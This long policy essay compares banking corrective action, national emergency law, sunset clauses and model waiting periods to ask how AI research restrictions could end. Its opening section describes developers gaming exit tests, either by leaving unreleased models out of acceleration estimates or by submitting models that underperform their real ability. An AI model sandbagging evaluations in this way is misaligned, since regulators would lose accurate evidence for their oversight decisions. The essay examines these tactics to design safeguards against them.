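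A law could use different measures for entry and exit. It might impose a restriction because of the pace of progress and lift it after companies' monitors had caught enough planted examples of misbehaviour in *k* consecutive tests. A halt on training would not improve those results by itself. But pace and monitoring results have different units, so there would no longer be a numerical gap between the thresholds. If the pace were still above the entry threshold when the monitors passed, the law would immediately impose the restriction again. To prevent that, legislators would have to decide in advance how much faster progress may go once the safeguards have improved.

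Developers can also manipulate a measurement once they know it matters. thezvi explains that counting Anthropic's unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. A company could therefore have met an exit threshold of 1.8 by leaving such models out. Requiring more readings would force it to hold models back for longer, but it could still use them internally to speed up its research, so the delay might do it little harm.

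Regulators could instead follow the Basel Committee and treat the number as a guide, checking it against other evidence. That would make manipulation harder but give officials more room to lift a restriction for political reasons. Regulators could also publish the threshold but keep the test tasks secret and change them each quarter, so that companies couldn't train models specifically for them. A company could still submit a model that performed below its real ability, so inspectors would also need access to the company's internal models and training records.

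## Release from corrective action in banking

Since the early 1990s, US banking law has used numerical thresholds to restrict individual banks and to release them, under a system called *prompt corrective action* (PCA). The thresholds apply to a bank's capital, the money, mostly from shareholders, that absorbs losses before they reach depositors. The law limits what a bank may do when its capital runs low, and some of those limits end when its capital recovers, without anyone having to decide that the bank is safe.

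Congress created prompt corrective action (PCA) in 1991, after critics blamed regulators for acting too late against failing banks. *Bank Supervision* (April 1991), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, covered 72 cases of banks that were struggling to meet minimum capital standards. It found that supervision failed in about half of these cases to raise the bank's capital or correct the causes of the shortage, and that regulators could and should have acted more forcefully in 37 cases. GAO recommended a "tripwire system" that would compel regulators to act on specific unsafe practices, but Congress tied most of the compulsory action to capital ratios.

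### The five capital categories

The table gives the current ratios for national banks from *Prompt Corrective Action* (2013) in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. The limit on brokered deposits and the deadline for closure come from GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011). Total capital, Tier 1 capital and common equity are progressively narrower definitions of capital, and regulators divide each by the bank's risk-weighted assets. The leverage ratio is Tier 1 capital divided by average total assets, without risk weights. Restrictions accumulate down the table, except that the brokered-deposit limit does not apply to well capitalised banks.

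| Category | Total capital | Tier 1 | Common equity | Leverage | Main restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 8% or more | 6.5% or more | 5% or more | Limits on dividends and management fees |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 6% or more | 4.5% or more | 4% or more | Limits on deposits obtained through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 6% | Below 4.5% | Below 4% | Closer monitoring, a capital restoration plan, limits on asset growth, prior approval for expansion |
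| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 4% | Below 3% | Below 3% | Limits on senior executives' pay |
| Critically undercapitalised | – | – | – | Tangible equity at or below 2% of total assets | Limits on activities and on payments to some creditors, and usually closure within 90 days |

A bank must meet every ratio to belong to one of the top two categories. A bank with 9% total capital and 6% Tier 1 capital is still undercapitalised if its leverage ratio is 3.5%.

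The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, can also treat a bank as one capital category lower because of unsafe conditions or practices. A bank under an order to maintain a specific capital level cannot count as well capitalised, however high its ratios are.

### How a bank climbs back

An undercapitalised bank normally has 45 days to submit a capital restoration plan, and the OCC has 60 days to respond. Under the U.S. Code, the regulator may accept the plan only if it rests on realistic assumptions, is likely to restore the bank's capital and would not appreciably increase the bank's risks. A bank that fails to submit an acceptable plan, or to carry it out, faces the restrictions for significantly undercapitalised banks.

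Any company that controls the bank must guarantee that the bank will comply with the plan. The company's liability is limited to 5% of the bank's assets or the amount needed to make the bank adequately capitalised, whichever is smaller. Suppose a bank has $10 billion of assets, or $8 billion after risk weighting, and $600 million of total capital. Its capital ratio is 7.5%, so it needs another $40 million to reach the 8% required to be adequately capitalised. If the bank breaks its plan while still $40 million short, the company owes at most $40 million, since 5% of the bank's assets would be $500 million.

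The guarantee lasts until the bank has been adequately capitalised on average during each of four consecutive calendar quarters. Averaging makes it harder for a bank to pass the test by raising its capital ratio for a single reporting day. The OCC must also notify the bank that it has passed.

The growth limits, pay limits and approval requirements can end much sooner, because they depend on the bank's category. If the bank in the example raises $40 million and meets the other ratios, it becomes adequately capitalised on the date its next quarterly report is due, unless an examination or a notice from the OCC changes its category first. The supervisor does not have to find that the bank's management has improved.

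The supervisor has to decide when to end measures it chose for a particular bank, such as a directive to dismiss an executive. The bank can ask the OCC to cancel the directive when circumstances change, but the directive normally stays in force while the OCC considers the request. A downgrade for unsafe practices also depends on the supervisor's judgement.

Banks enter and leave the undercapitalised category at the same ratios, so a bank whose capital ratio hovers around 8% could repeatedly gain and lose its growth limit. The guarantee would start and stop less often. If the bank had an independent 80% chance of meeting the ratios each quarter, the growth limit would last 1.25 quarters on average and the guarantee about seven.

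### Orders that end by decision

Capital ratios cannot show whether a bank is cheating its customers or failing to control its staff. Regulators handle these problems with enforcement orders, which have traditionally been much harder to get out of than restrictions based on capital ratios. Under a 2024 OCC order, TD Bank had to make every required correction, and the corrections had to work. The OCC then had to verify and validate them after enough time had passed to show that the improvements would last.

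The Federal Reserve's order against Wells Fargo shows how long release from corrective action can take. On 2 February 2018, the Federal Reserve (2018) barred the bank from growing beyond its total assets at the end of 2017, measured as an average over two quarters, because of widespread consumer abuses and compliance failures. Wells Fargo also agreed to replace four directors that year.

The Federal Reserve's *Order to Cease and Desist* (2018) set conditions for lifting the cap:

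- Within 60 days, Wells Fargo had to submit plans for better board oversight and risk management.
- The Fed had to accept the plans in writing.
- The bank had to put them into practice, and outside experts had to review the improvements to the Fed's satisfaction.
- The Fed had to confirm in writing that the bank had met all the conditions.

The order set a deadline of 30 September 2018 for the outside review, less than eight months after it was issued. It didn't set a date for ending the cap, and it allowed the Fed to extend any deadline. When Wells Fargo announced the order, its chief executive said the bank had already made significant improvements (*CEO Sloan cites efforts well underway to enhance company's compliance and operational*). The Fed lifted the cap on 3 June 2025, more than six and a half years after the review was due.

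The conditions specified the documents and reviews the Fed wanted, but not how good the bank's risk management had to be. The final decision was also the Fed's, since it had to be satisfied with the outside experts' review. When it lifted the cap, the Federal Reserve (2025) said that it had studied the outside assessments, made its own and found that the bank had met all the conditions. Reg Report's *Fed removes growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025) records that Michael Barr, a Fed governor, said the bank had reached the required standard but would still need focused management, strong board oversight and strict supervision.

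Critics had reasons to doubt that the bank had changed enough. In a letter to the Fed that month, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee listed other government actions against Wells Fargo, including a $35 million fine for failing to act in investment clients' best interest. But fines for past conduct do not show whether the bank's controls were good enough by 2025.

The rest of the order stayed in force for nine months after the Fed lifted the cap on the bank's growth. Once the improvements had become part of ordinary business, the order required a second outside review to test whether they worked and would last. The Federal Reserve (2026) ended the order on 5 March 2026, after Wells Fargo had completed both reviews. The bank then had no public consent orders outstanding for the first time in at least 15 years, according to Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Free of Consent Orders for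 First Time in 15 Years* (2026).

### A faster way out of enforcement orders

US regulators have made enforcement orders easier to end. In November 2025, the Fed told examiners not to keep a requirement in place just to see whether a fix would last. Simpson Thacher's *Fed Issues New Principles to Significantly Shift Bank Supervisory Priorities* (2025) explains that examiners should end the requirement once the bank has fully fixed the problem, then monitor the bank and act if the problem returns. Roland (2025) reports in *US Fed supervisors told to defer to bank's own enforcement audits* that supervisors should also defer to a bank's own audits if they rate its audit function satisfactory.

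The OCC made a similar change in August 2026. It now ends an order once a bank is in "substantial compliance", even if the bank has not met some minor requirements (OCC, 2026). The OCC's *Bank Enforcement Actions and Related Matters* (2026) also discourages staff from leaving individual capital requirements in place indefinitely. To keep one for more than 18 months, staff must state their specific concerns and get approval.

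When a regulator ends an order first and monitors afterwards, a bank that has fixed its problems does not have to wait unnecessarily. If the fixes fail, the regulator can issue a new order, although customers may already have lost money. This approach is riskier for AI, because a new order would not undo any training done in the meantime.

### Whether prompt corrective action works

PCA had its first severe test in the financial crisis that began in 2007. GAO's 2011 review followed every bank that fell into the undercapitalised category or below between January 2006 and September 2010. Of these 569 banks:

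- 270 failed.
- 223 were still open but remained undercapitalised or on the regulators' list of problem banks.
- 46 had dissolved with little or no loss to the deposit insurance fund.
- 30 were open, no longer undercapitalised and off the problem list.

So only about 5% had clearly recovered by the end of the period. But many of the others had entered the process recently, and new shareholders are hard to find in a recession. The regulators told GAO that they had not designed PCA for such a sudden decline.

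The results were also poor for the insurance fund, which Congress had meant PCA to protect. All 270 failures cost the fund money, with a median loss of 27.7% of the bank's assets. Another 25 banks failed without going through PCA, and the fund's median loss on those was 29.1%. After GAO adjusted for differences in the banks' financial condition, PCA appeared to reduce losses by one to three percentage points, but the difference was not statistically significant.

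This comparison covers only banks that failed, so it leaves out any bank that raised capital early to stay above the thresholds. Officials at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation considered such early capital raising one of PCA's benefits. They also said that the 90-day closure rule gave potential buyers time to inspect a failing bank, which led to higher bids. PCA may therefore have saved more money than the comparison suggests, but GAO's figures do not show how much more.

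GAO attributed the poor results mainly to how late capital falls. A bank can make bad loans for years before it records enough losses to reduce its capital much. At the end of 2007, problem loans made up 3.2% of assets at banks that later failed, compared with 1% at healthy banks. Capital often crossed a threshold only shortly before the bank failed, and nearly half of the failed banks had been undercapitalised for two quarters or less.

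Other measures gave earlier warning. GAO built a statistical model that used earnings, problem loans, easily sold assets and unstable funding as well as capital. GAO used data from early 2008 to estimate the chance of failure within a year, which averaged 20% for the banks that would fail without triggering PCA and 3% for healthy banks. *Fixing prompt corrective action* (Kupiec, 2016) later proposed another early warning measure, which compares a bank's resources with its bad assets.

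Of 252 failed banks that GAO checked, 82.5% had been on a regulator's watch list within two years of failure, and the median time from listing to failure was 631 days. But the regulators did not consistently act on those warnings, much as GAO had found in 1991. GAO recommended that they consider adding earlier triggers, though it acknowledged that more sensitive triggers would also catch more healthy banks. Regulators have since raised some of the capital requirements, but the ratios that define the categories still measure only capital.

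These findings are more useful for deciding when to impose restrictions than when to lift them. GAO counted failures and losses, but not how often banks restored their ratios and then fell short again, so its review cannot show whether four quarters is long enough.

### What an AI law could borrow

An AI law could set out its categories and the restrictions for each in advance, as the prompt corrective action (PCA) rules do in banking. Developers would then know what they had to fix and what they would regain by fixing it. Anthropic had no such guide when the US government restricted two of its models in June 2026.

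The law could also have fixed rules lift some restrictions and supervisors lift others. A limit on new training runs might end automatically once a developer's monitors had caught enough planted examples of misbehaviour in four consecutive quarters. A supervisor would still have to approve lifting measures meant for one company, such as an order to reorganise its security team. The regulator should run the tests throughout each quarter, so that the developer could not prepare for a single test day.

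For AI developers, the hard part is choosing the threshold for release. Bankers and regulators measure capital and losses in dollars, so they can calculate that a bank is $40 million short, and the bank can fill the gap by selling shares. Nobody has agreed on a ratio for comparing an AI developer's safeguards with the danger from its models. A monitor that catches 99% of planted misbehaviour might be adequate for a weak model but not for a much more capable one. Until researchers can make that comparison, a law that released developers automatically would make a judgement look more precise than it is.

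The banks' experience is also a reason not to use serious accidents as the main measure. Accidents, like losses of capital, may become visible only after the underlying problem has grown. Unmonitored activity, unpatched security flaws and misbehaviour that staff stopped in time could give earlier warning. But a company that knows reporting such problems might prolong a restriction has a reason to look less hard for them.

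A limit like Wells Fargo's would be less stable for an AI company. The Fed kept the bank at roughly the same size for more than seven years by capping its assets in dollars. But a fixed cap on computing power loosens as training methods improve. Even at the lowest rate of improvement that Cunningham and colleagues collected, a developer could do about 20 times as much under the cap by the end of the same period.

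## Expiry dates and the ending of declared emergencies

The Federal Reserve's order against Wells Fargo had no end date, so the cap on the bank's growth would have stayed in place if the Fed had done nothing. A *sunset clause* reverses this default by ending a law or a power on a set date unless somebody renews it. If 45 members of a 100-member legislature wanted to keep a restriction on automated AI research, 45 wanted to lift it and 10 abstained, neither side would have a majority. The restriction would then continue if it had no sunset clause and end on the set date if it had one.

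Whether a restriction should lapse or continue in a deadlock depends on how dangerous the research is likely to be on the expiry date. Someone who thinks lifting the restriction too early would do far more harm than a further delay should support automatic expiry only if they are almost certain, months or years in advance, that the research will be safe by then.

### Four things that can expire

A law on automated AI research could put an end date on any of four things:

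- The finding that there is an emergency. Every restriction that depends on the finding then ends at once, but the government can issue a new finding the next day.
- A single order. One company or model goes free while others stay restricted.
- The statute. Officials lose the power to impose any restriction until the legislature passes a new law.
- The agency. If companies need its licence to train a model, its disappearance turns the licensing system into a complete ban. If they may train unless it objects, nothing restrains them any more.

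A president can lift the restrictions imposed under a declared emergency without ending the emergency. President Carter declared a second emergency over Iran in April 1980. In January 1981, he revoked the trade prohibitions imposed under it but left the emergency in effect. No president appears to have ended or renewed it since, according to the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026), a list kept by a law institute at New York University.

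An AI law could let the restrictions expire but keep the reporting duties and the inspectors, so that the government would notice if the danger came back. If everything expired on the same day, officials would lose their means of monitoring companies just as those companies resumed their largest training runs.

### The National Emergencies Act

A US president who declares a national emergency gains access to more than 130 special powers, including powers to restrict travel and close communications facilities, according to *Reforming the National Emergencies Act*, a fact sheet from the government watchdog POGO. In the early 1970s, a Senate committee studied what would happen if Congress ended the only emergency it knew of, which President Truman had declared in 1950. The committee found that three others were also in effect, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies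 Act* (2025). One was Franklin Roosevelt's banking emergency of 1933, Little writes on History.com.

Congress ended all four through the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which also set rules for ending new ones. The president can end an emergency by proclamation, and Congress can vote to end it. Otherwise it lapses on its anniversary, unless the president publishes a renewal notice in the preceding 90 days. The president can renew it without anyone's approval and without showing that the danger remains.

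Under the Act's text on GovInfo, ending an emergency does not cancel earlier actions, pending proceedings or penalties for earlier violations. An AI law would need a similar clause, because without one a company could train a forbidden model in the last weeks of a restriction and escape punishment once the restriction expired.

Congress also required each house to meet every six months during an emergency "to consider a vote" on ending it. Representative Romano Mazzoli told the House that members were "consciously and deliberately forcing ourselves" to confront the problem. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee met twice in 1980 to review the Iran emergency. The Congressional Research Service found no public record of Congress or its committees discussing whether to end an emergency between then and the Congress of 2005–2006. An emergency continued even if Congress skipped a review, so members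 had little reason to hold one.

### How Congress lost its veto

Under the 1976 Act, Congress could end an emergency by a *concurrent resolution*, which needs a majority in both houses but not the president's signature. Any member could use fast-track procedures to bring one to the floor, according to the Niskanen Center's *There’s Bipartisan Consensus on Reforming the National Emergency System*.

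The Supreme Court made this veto unusable in 1983, in *INS v. Chadha*. Immigration officials had allowed Jagdish Chadha to stay in the United States, and the House had overruled them on its own. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the president. A concurrent resolution passes both houses but never goes to the president, so in 1985 Congress replaced it with a *joint resolution*, which the president can veto.

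| Rule | If Congress does nothing | What it takes to end an emergency the president wants to keep |
|---|---|---|
| The 1976 Act as passed | The emergency continues while the president renews it | A majority in both houses |
| The Act since *Chadha* | The emergency continues while the president renews it | In practice, two-thirds of both houses |
| Recent reform bills | The emergency ends after about 30 days | Either house withholds its approval |

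In 2019, both houses of Congress voted to end President Trump's emergency at the southern border. He vetoed the resolution, and the House voted 248 to 181 to override the veto, 38 votes short of the required two-thirds.

In the nearly half a century to February 2025, members of Congress introduced 16 resolutions to end emergencies, and only one became law. It ended the national emergency over COVID-19 on 10 April 2023. The Heritage Foundation's *The Constitution and Emergencies* notes that Congress passed it despite President Biden's opposition, but Biden signed it. He could probably have kept the emergency in place by vetoing the resolution, since the House had passed it by only 229 to 197. His administration had already planned to end the emergency on 11 May, so the resolution ended it only a month early.

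The Act's deadlines have not helped much either. A committee has 15 days to report a resolution and the full house has three more days to vote, then the other house has the same time. Both houses could finish in 36 days, or 48 if they had to reconcile different versions. But the Act has no means of enforcing these deadlines, and neither house has ever fully used the procedure. In March 2025, the House of Representatives voted that no day in the rest of that year's session would count as a calendar day for resolutions against the tariff emergencies of 1 February, so the committee's 15 days could not run out. Members could suspend a deadline they set for themselves in an AI law in the same way.

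### What happens at the anniversary

POGO counts more than 40 national emergencies in force, and The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* puts the number at 48. The oldest is the first Iran emergency, which Carter declared on 14 November 1979 after the seizure of the US embassy in Tehran. According to the Brennan Center's list, Trump renewed it in November 2025, when it was almost 46 years old.

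The list also makes it possible to count how emergencies end. Presidents declared 33 of them between November 1979 and 14 September 2001. By June 2026, these had turned out as follows:

| Outcome | Number of emergencies |
|---|---|
| A president revoked it | 22 |
| Still in force through renewals | 9 |
| Lapsed for lack of renewal | 1 |
| Apparently neither ended nor renewed | 1 |

The emergency that lapsed protected Russian property connected with uranium from dismantled nuclear weapons. It expired in June 2013, but a year earlier President Obama had declared a new emergency that protected the same property. Another emergency, over Iran's oil industry, technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because of the date on the previous renewal notice. The next notice revived it, and it was still in force in 2026.

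Four of the 22 revocations came in orders that also declared a new emergency on the same subject, so even that count overstates how often emergencies ended.

A government can keep a power after the law behind it has expired, as the United States did with export controls. Congress repeatedly failed to renew the main export control statute before its expiry date. Presidents declared six emergencies between 1983 and 2001 to keep the regulations in effect. Congress passed a permanent export control law in 2018, yet the 2001 emergency was still in force in June 2026. An expiry date in an AI law would be similarly weak if the government could impose the same restriction under another statute.

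Expiry dates by themselves therefore ended almost none of these emergencies. Presidents ended them when they had decided to change policy. The need to renew may have prompted some of those decisions, but the list is not enough to tell. Most of the emergencies also support sanctions against foreign governments or groups, which few Americans have a strong interest in lifting. But a restriction on AI research would cost some of the richest US companies money every day, and they would press the president to let it lapse.

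### The surveillance powers of 2001

An expiry date can matter more when the legislature must vote on renewal. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act and set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. Congress extended them briefly, then made 14 of them permanent in March 2006. It set a new expiry date for the other two, which covered business records and wiretaps that follow a person from phone to phone, and later extended them several more times.

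In 2013, Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), revealed that the agency was using the business records provision to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. The provision lapsed on 1 June 2015 because the Senate could not agree on terms. A day later, Congress restored it in a law that ended the NSA's bulk collection. Opponents could win this concession because supporters needed a new law to keep the power. The provision lapsed again in March 2020, and Congress did not renew it, although investigators could still use it in cases they had already begun.

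Fourteen of the 16 powers became permanent at the first serious test, and the other two lasted more than 18 years. The sunset clause did give Congress an occasion to fix a power the public had turned against. But the last two powers lapsed after a political dispute over surveillance, not after a finding that terrorism had become less dangerous. A restriction on AI research could likewise lapse because legislators deadlocked over an unrelated amendment, even if the danger was as great as before.

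### Making silence end an emergency

Members of both parties have introduced bills to restore Congress's control over emergencies, including the REPUBLIC Act (U.S. Senate, 2024) and a draft of the *Article One Act* (U.S. House, 2026). Under these bills, an emergency would end after about 30 days unless Congress approved it. An approved emergency could last up to a year, and each one-year renewal would require both an executive order from the president and a joint resolution of Congress.

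Under these bills, an emergency that 55 of 100 senators opposed would end, whereas today it could continue indefinitely. The bills would also make it harder to keep an emergency that was still needed, because it would end if a closely divided Congress took no vote, whether or not most members thought the danger had passed.

Thirty days is also short for an AI emergency. METR needed 11 weeks to assess the acceleration at Anthropic, so Congress would have to vote before independent evaluators could complete a similar study. Congress would have little evidence beyond what had led the government to act. An initial period of four or five months would leave time for such a study and for Congress to read it.

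### Expiry in AI bills

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would set up a testing programme for advanced AI at the US Department of Energy. Unless Congress renewed it, the programme would end after a fixed term, even if its latest tests had found serious problems.

The bill that Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulations are in place (Common Dreams, 2026). Unlike a restriction with a sunset clause, the pause would continue if officials and legislators did nothing. Companies that want to resume development would therefore have a strong reason to support new regulations, but also to accept the weakest ones that would count as comprehensive.

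### A waiting period for each model

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a waiting period during which a company may not use a newly trained model to improve future ones, so each model's restriction has an expiry date. Amodei calls for legislation to slow AI development and rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. The wait would apply to frontier models with significantly greater capabilities. It would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially. Without an extension, each model would become available for research when the wait ended, but the rule would still apply to the next model.

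US merger law works similarly. Companies planning certain mergers must notify the government and wait. If the agencies have serious concerns, they can demand more information, which the companies must provide before a second waiting period begins. The agencies do this in only 2% to 3% of reported deals, according to Mondaq's *DOJ’s New “expedited Consideration” Merger Review Framework* (2026). The other deals can go ahead without a finding that they are harmless, so officials can concentrate on the few that worry them. An AI agency would have far fewer models to review but would be much less sure which ones to worry about. It would need enough staff to test each model within the waiting period, or it would learn little before the period ended.

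The law would also have to define when the wait begins. Otherwise, a company could call a model finished early and keep improving it during the wait. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that the wait begin when the company files a *hash* with an auditor. A hash is a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, so any further training would produce a different one. Each saved version would need its own filing, and the company could use it only for safety testing until its wait was over.

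In this design, the wait would start at 10 days and might grow to 90, since more capable models may have problems that take longer to find. An auditor could release one version early to deal with a specific incident, such as a model already causing damage. The company could keep training during the wait. Annawang decided against blocking the training of the next version, partly because companies would then save fewer versions for testing and partly because research methods would keep improving while training was paused.

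Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait, which may become longer, exempts alignment, security and safety work. *Same Song, New Ticker*, on techtrenches.dev, objects that Anthropic itself draws the line between that work and research to make models more capable. The line is hard for anyone to draw, because better methods for supervising a model can also make it more useful, and code written for a safety experiment may speed up other experiments. Embedded evaluators, outside experts with roughly the same access as employees, could check how Anthropic applies the exemption, but the public would benefit only if the evaluators were free to report their findings.

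### How much time a wait would buy

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that making researchers wait 60 days before using each new model would delay superintelligence by 126 days, and that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers can keep using the best model that has already completed its wait, which is only slightly behind the newest one.

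These figures come from the AI Futures Project's model of how AI takes over AI research. One of its milestones is an AI coder so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes the August version of the model, which estimates when this will happen partly from how much AI already speeds up engineers. If engineers work *u* times as fast with AI, the forecasters estimate how quickly *u* − 1 doubles and extend the trend until it reaches the level expected of that coder.

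A much simpler calculation gives similar delays. Let *τ* be the waiting period, and let research accelerate from speed *v*₀ to speed *v*₁ as the deployed models improve. The delay is then approximately

delay ≈ *τ* × ln(*v*₁/*v*₀)

Each time research speed grows by a factor of *e*, the wait therefore adds about one more waiting period to the total delay. This gives:

| Growth in research speed | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 60-day wait | Delay from a 90-day wait |
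|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 10 days | 42 days | 62 days |
| 10× | 32 days | 138 days | 207 days |
| 100× | 64 days | 276 days | 414 days |

Gould and Bostock's estimates are close to the row for tenfold growth. The formula tends to overstate the effect of longer waits because it assumes research speed changes little during a single wait.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. He estimates that a 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These figures are medians from wide distributions. They assume that the longer wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. His estimates broadly agree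 with Gould and Bostock's, but both sets come from AI Futures Project modelling, so they are not independent evidence.

The model's dates depend heavily on untested assumptions. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) includes a variant in which AI learns much more slowly to judge whether an experimental result will matter in real use. This change alone moves the arrival of AI that outperforms top experts from June 2027 to February 2029. Estimates of the delay may be more stable than these dates, because in the simple formula the delay depends on how much research speeds up in total, not on when the speedup happens.

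Lifland's model also suggests that a waiting period is a better use of time than a late start to training, because it slows the research itself. Postponing Anthropic's next pretraining run by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days in the model, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

Amodei wrote in his first essay on pacing that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. By the formula, if research speeds up tenfold, gaining one year would take a wait of more than five months, and gaining two would take more than ten. Under Amodei's proposal, an agency could impose waits that long only by using its power to lengthen the initial wait.

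## Renewal votes that need ever larger majorities

US presidents have kept some national emergencies going for decades because renewing one takes only a published notice. Bruce Ackerman, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, proposed requiring a larger legislative majority for each renewal. Under such a *rising supermajority*, a restriction ends when its support falls below the required share of votes, even if most legislators still want it.

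### Ackerman's proposal

Ackerman (2004) wrote *The Emergency Constitution* about terrorism after the attacks of September 2001, mainly with the power to detain suspects without the evidence that criminal law requires in mind. Under his proposal, a president could act alone for one week, or for two if the legislature was not in session. The emergency would then lapse unless the legislature approved it by simple majority for two or three months. The next two months would need 60% of the votes, the two after that 70%, and every later extension 80%. In a shorter version for The American Prospect, Ackerman wrote that he had "no stake in these particular details".

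Ackerman's main worry was that if a bare majority kept renewing emergency powers, people would stop thinking of them as exceptional. Longer emergencies also do more harm to detainees, since six months in detention disrupts a life far more than a week does. A governing party can also use an emergency to win elections by telling voters to unite behind the government. Ackerman therefore wanted to let smaller and smaller minorities end an emergency as it went on. A president who expected to need the opposition's votes later would also have a reason to use the powers sparingly.

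The rising thresholds also suit how legislators behave after an attack. Members with doubts can vote for the emergency at first, when it would pass anyway, and oppose it later without looking weak on terrorism. Ackerman imagined an emergency ending this way on a vote of 79 to 21.

A minority can use this power sensibly only if it has the same information as the government. Ackerman would give the opposition a majority on the oversight committees, which would have immediate access to all government documents and would report before each vote. For AI, such a committee would also need access to company records, because 21 legislators who had seen only a redacted report like METR's on Anthropic would have little basis for overruling the other 79.

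Ackerman also stops a majority from declaring a new emergency the next day. After an emergency lapses at the 80% step, a new one needs 80% at first, 70% after two months, then 60%, and a simple majority only after six months. This delay would be risky for AI, because developers could make a great deal of progress in those six months while most legislators, persuaded by new evidence of danger, still lacked the votes to declare a new emergency.

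### South Africa's 60% rule

Section 37 of South Africa's constitution contains the first rule of this kind in any constitution, according to Ackerman. A state of emergency lasts at most 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it. Each extension can last up to three months. The first needs a simple majority, and every later one needs 60% of the Assembly's members. The drafters had lived through the long state of emergency under apartheid.

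The requirement never rises above 60%, so a dominant party can meet it alone. The African National Congress won 266 of the 400 seats in 1999, when 240 votes would have been enough.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, South Africa's government avoided the votes required by section 37 by using a different law. In March 2020 it declared a national state of disaster under the Disaster Management Act, which lets a minister extend it a month at a time without a vote in the Assembly. The state of disaster lasted until April 2022, and the government used it to confine people to their homes and ban alcohol sales. An emergency of that length under section 37 would have needed at least seven votes of 60%. Unlike a state of emergency, the state of disaster did not allow the government to suspend constitutional rights, so the courts could still strike down individual measures. A US government that needed ever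 larger majorities to renew AI restrictions could try to avoid those votes by using export controls instead.

### An example with 100 members

Suppose a chamber of 100 members restricts automated AI research, and every two months all of them vote on whether to continue the restriction. In one case, support starts at 78 and falls by four at each vote as the danger recedes. In the other, the danger stays the same and support stays at 79.

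| Months after the first vote | Votes needed | Falling support | Steady support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51 | 78, passes | 79, passes |
| 2 | 60 | 74, passes | 79, passes |
| 4 | 70 | 70, just passes | 79, passes |
| 6 | 80 | 66, fails | 79, fails |

The restriction ends after six months in both cases. Ackerman wants roughly this result when support is falling, although two-thirds of the members would still have kept the restriction. When support is steady, 21 members end it without any new evidence that the research has become safer.

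Requiring a larger majority for renewal raises the level of danger at which the restriction ends. Members disagree about *H*, the harm from lifting the restriction too early, and *D*, the benefit lost by waiting, so they tolerate different values of *p*, the probability that the research is still too dangerous. Suppose the members in the middle of the chamber think *H* is 99 times *D*, so they would lift the restriction once *p* fell below 1%. The 21 members most eager to lift it think *H* is at most four times *D*, so they would accept any *p* below 20%. If everyone agrees that *p* is 10%, the restriction survives under a simple-majority rule but ends under the 80% rule. The change in the voting rule has raised the tolerated *p* from 1% to at least 20% in six months, without any new evidence about the danger.

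The rule also makes lobbying against the restriction cheaper. A company that wants it lifted needs support from 50 members at the first vote and only 21 at the fourth.

### Objections and replies

Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, doubted that the votes would go as Ackerman hoped. They drew on work by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argued that people who largely agree tend to become more extreme after discussing a subject, and that doubters may keep quiet when most of their colleagues disagree with them. Repeated votes and supermajority requirements could strengthen these effects, so the 60% and 70% votes might draw waverers into the majority instead of giving them a chance to leave it. Ackerman replied that this kind of research is better suited to juries. Tribe and Gudridge conceded that nobody could predict how legislators would vote. Neither side had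 evidence from a legislature that had used such a rule.

They also pointed out that terrorists could read the timetable and plan their next attack for when the powers lapsed. AI companies could prepare for a lapse more easily, since they could do so openly and legally. A company that expected the 80% vote to fail could have its chips, data and training code ready to start a very large run the next morning.

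Tribe and Gudridge's broadest objection was that emergency powers come at the wrong time. If the risk of terrorism is constant, the government needs preventive powers on 10 September even more than on 12 September. They suggested that the government may need narrow powers all the time, whereas Ackerman's emergency is broad and "short when it needs to be long".

In his reply, *This Is Not a War* (2004), Ackerman expects that presidents without a limited emergency to declare would instead declare a "war on terrorism", which has no clear end and which courts are unlikely to restrain. A temporary emergency might be worse than narrow, permanent powers adopted calmly, but still better than what a frightened government would actually choose. The US government's use of export controls against Anthropic gives this some support, since officials had no AI law designed for the purpose.

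David Cole, a law professor at Georgetown, objected to the detention power itself. In *The Priority of Morality* (2004), he argued that detaining people without suspicion to reassure the public treats them as means to a "dubious public relations end". He also thought such detention should reassure no one. A halt on AI research detains nobody, so most of this objection does not apply. But if a government kept a halt mainly to calm voters after it had stopped reducing the danger, patients would wait longer for new treatments so that other people could feel safer.

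### The assumption that emergencies fade

Ackerman designed his rule for occasional attacks with quiet periods between them. He wrote that if attacks became too frequent, no legal structure would prevent a disaster for civil liberties. He also expected that governments could not keep 80% support for long unless terrorists struck repeatedly. Under his rule, then, legislators would learn of a continuing danger from new attacks, which would persuade the last few of them to vote for renewal.

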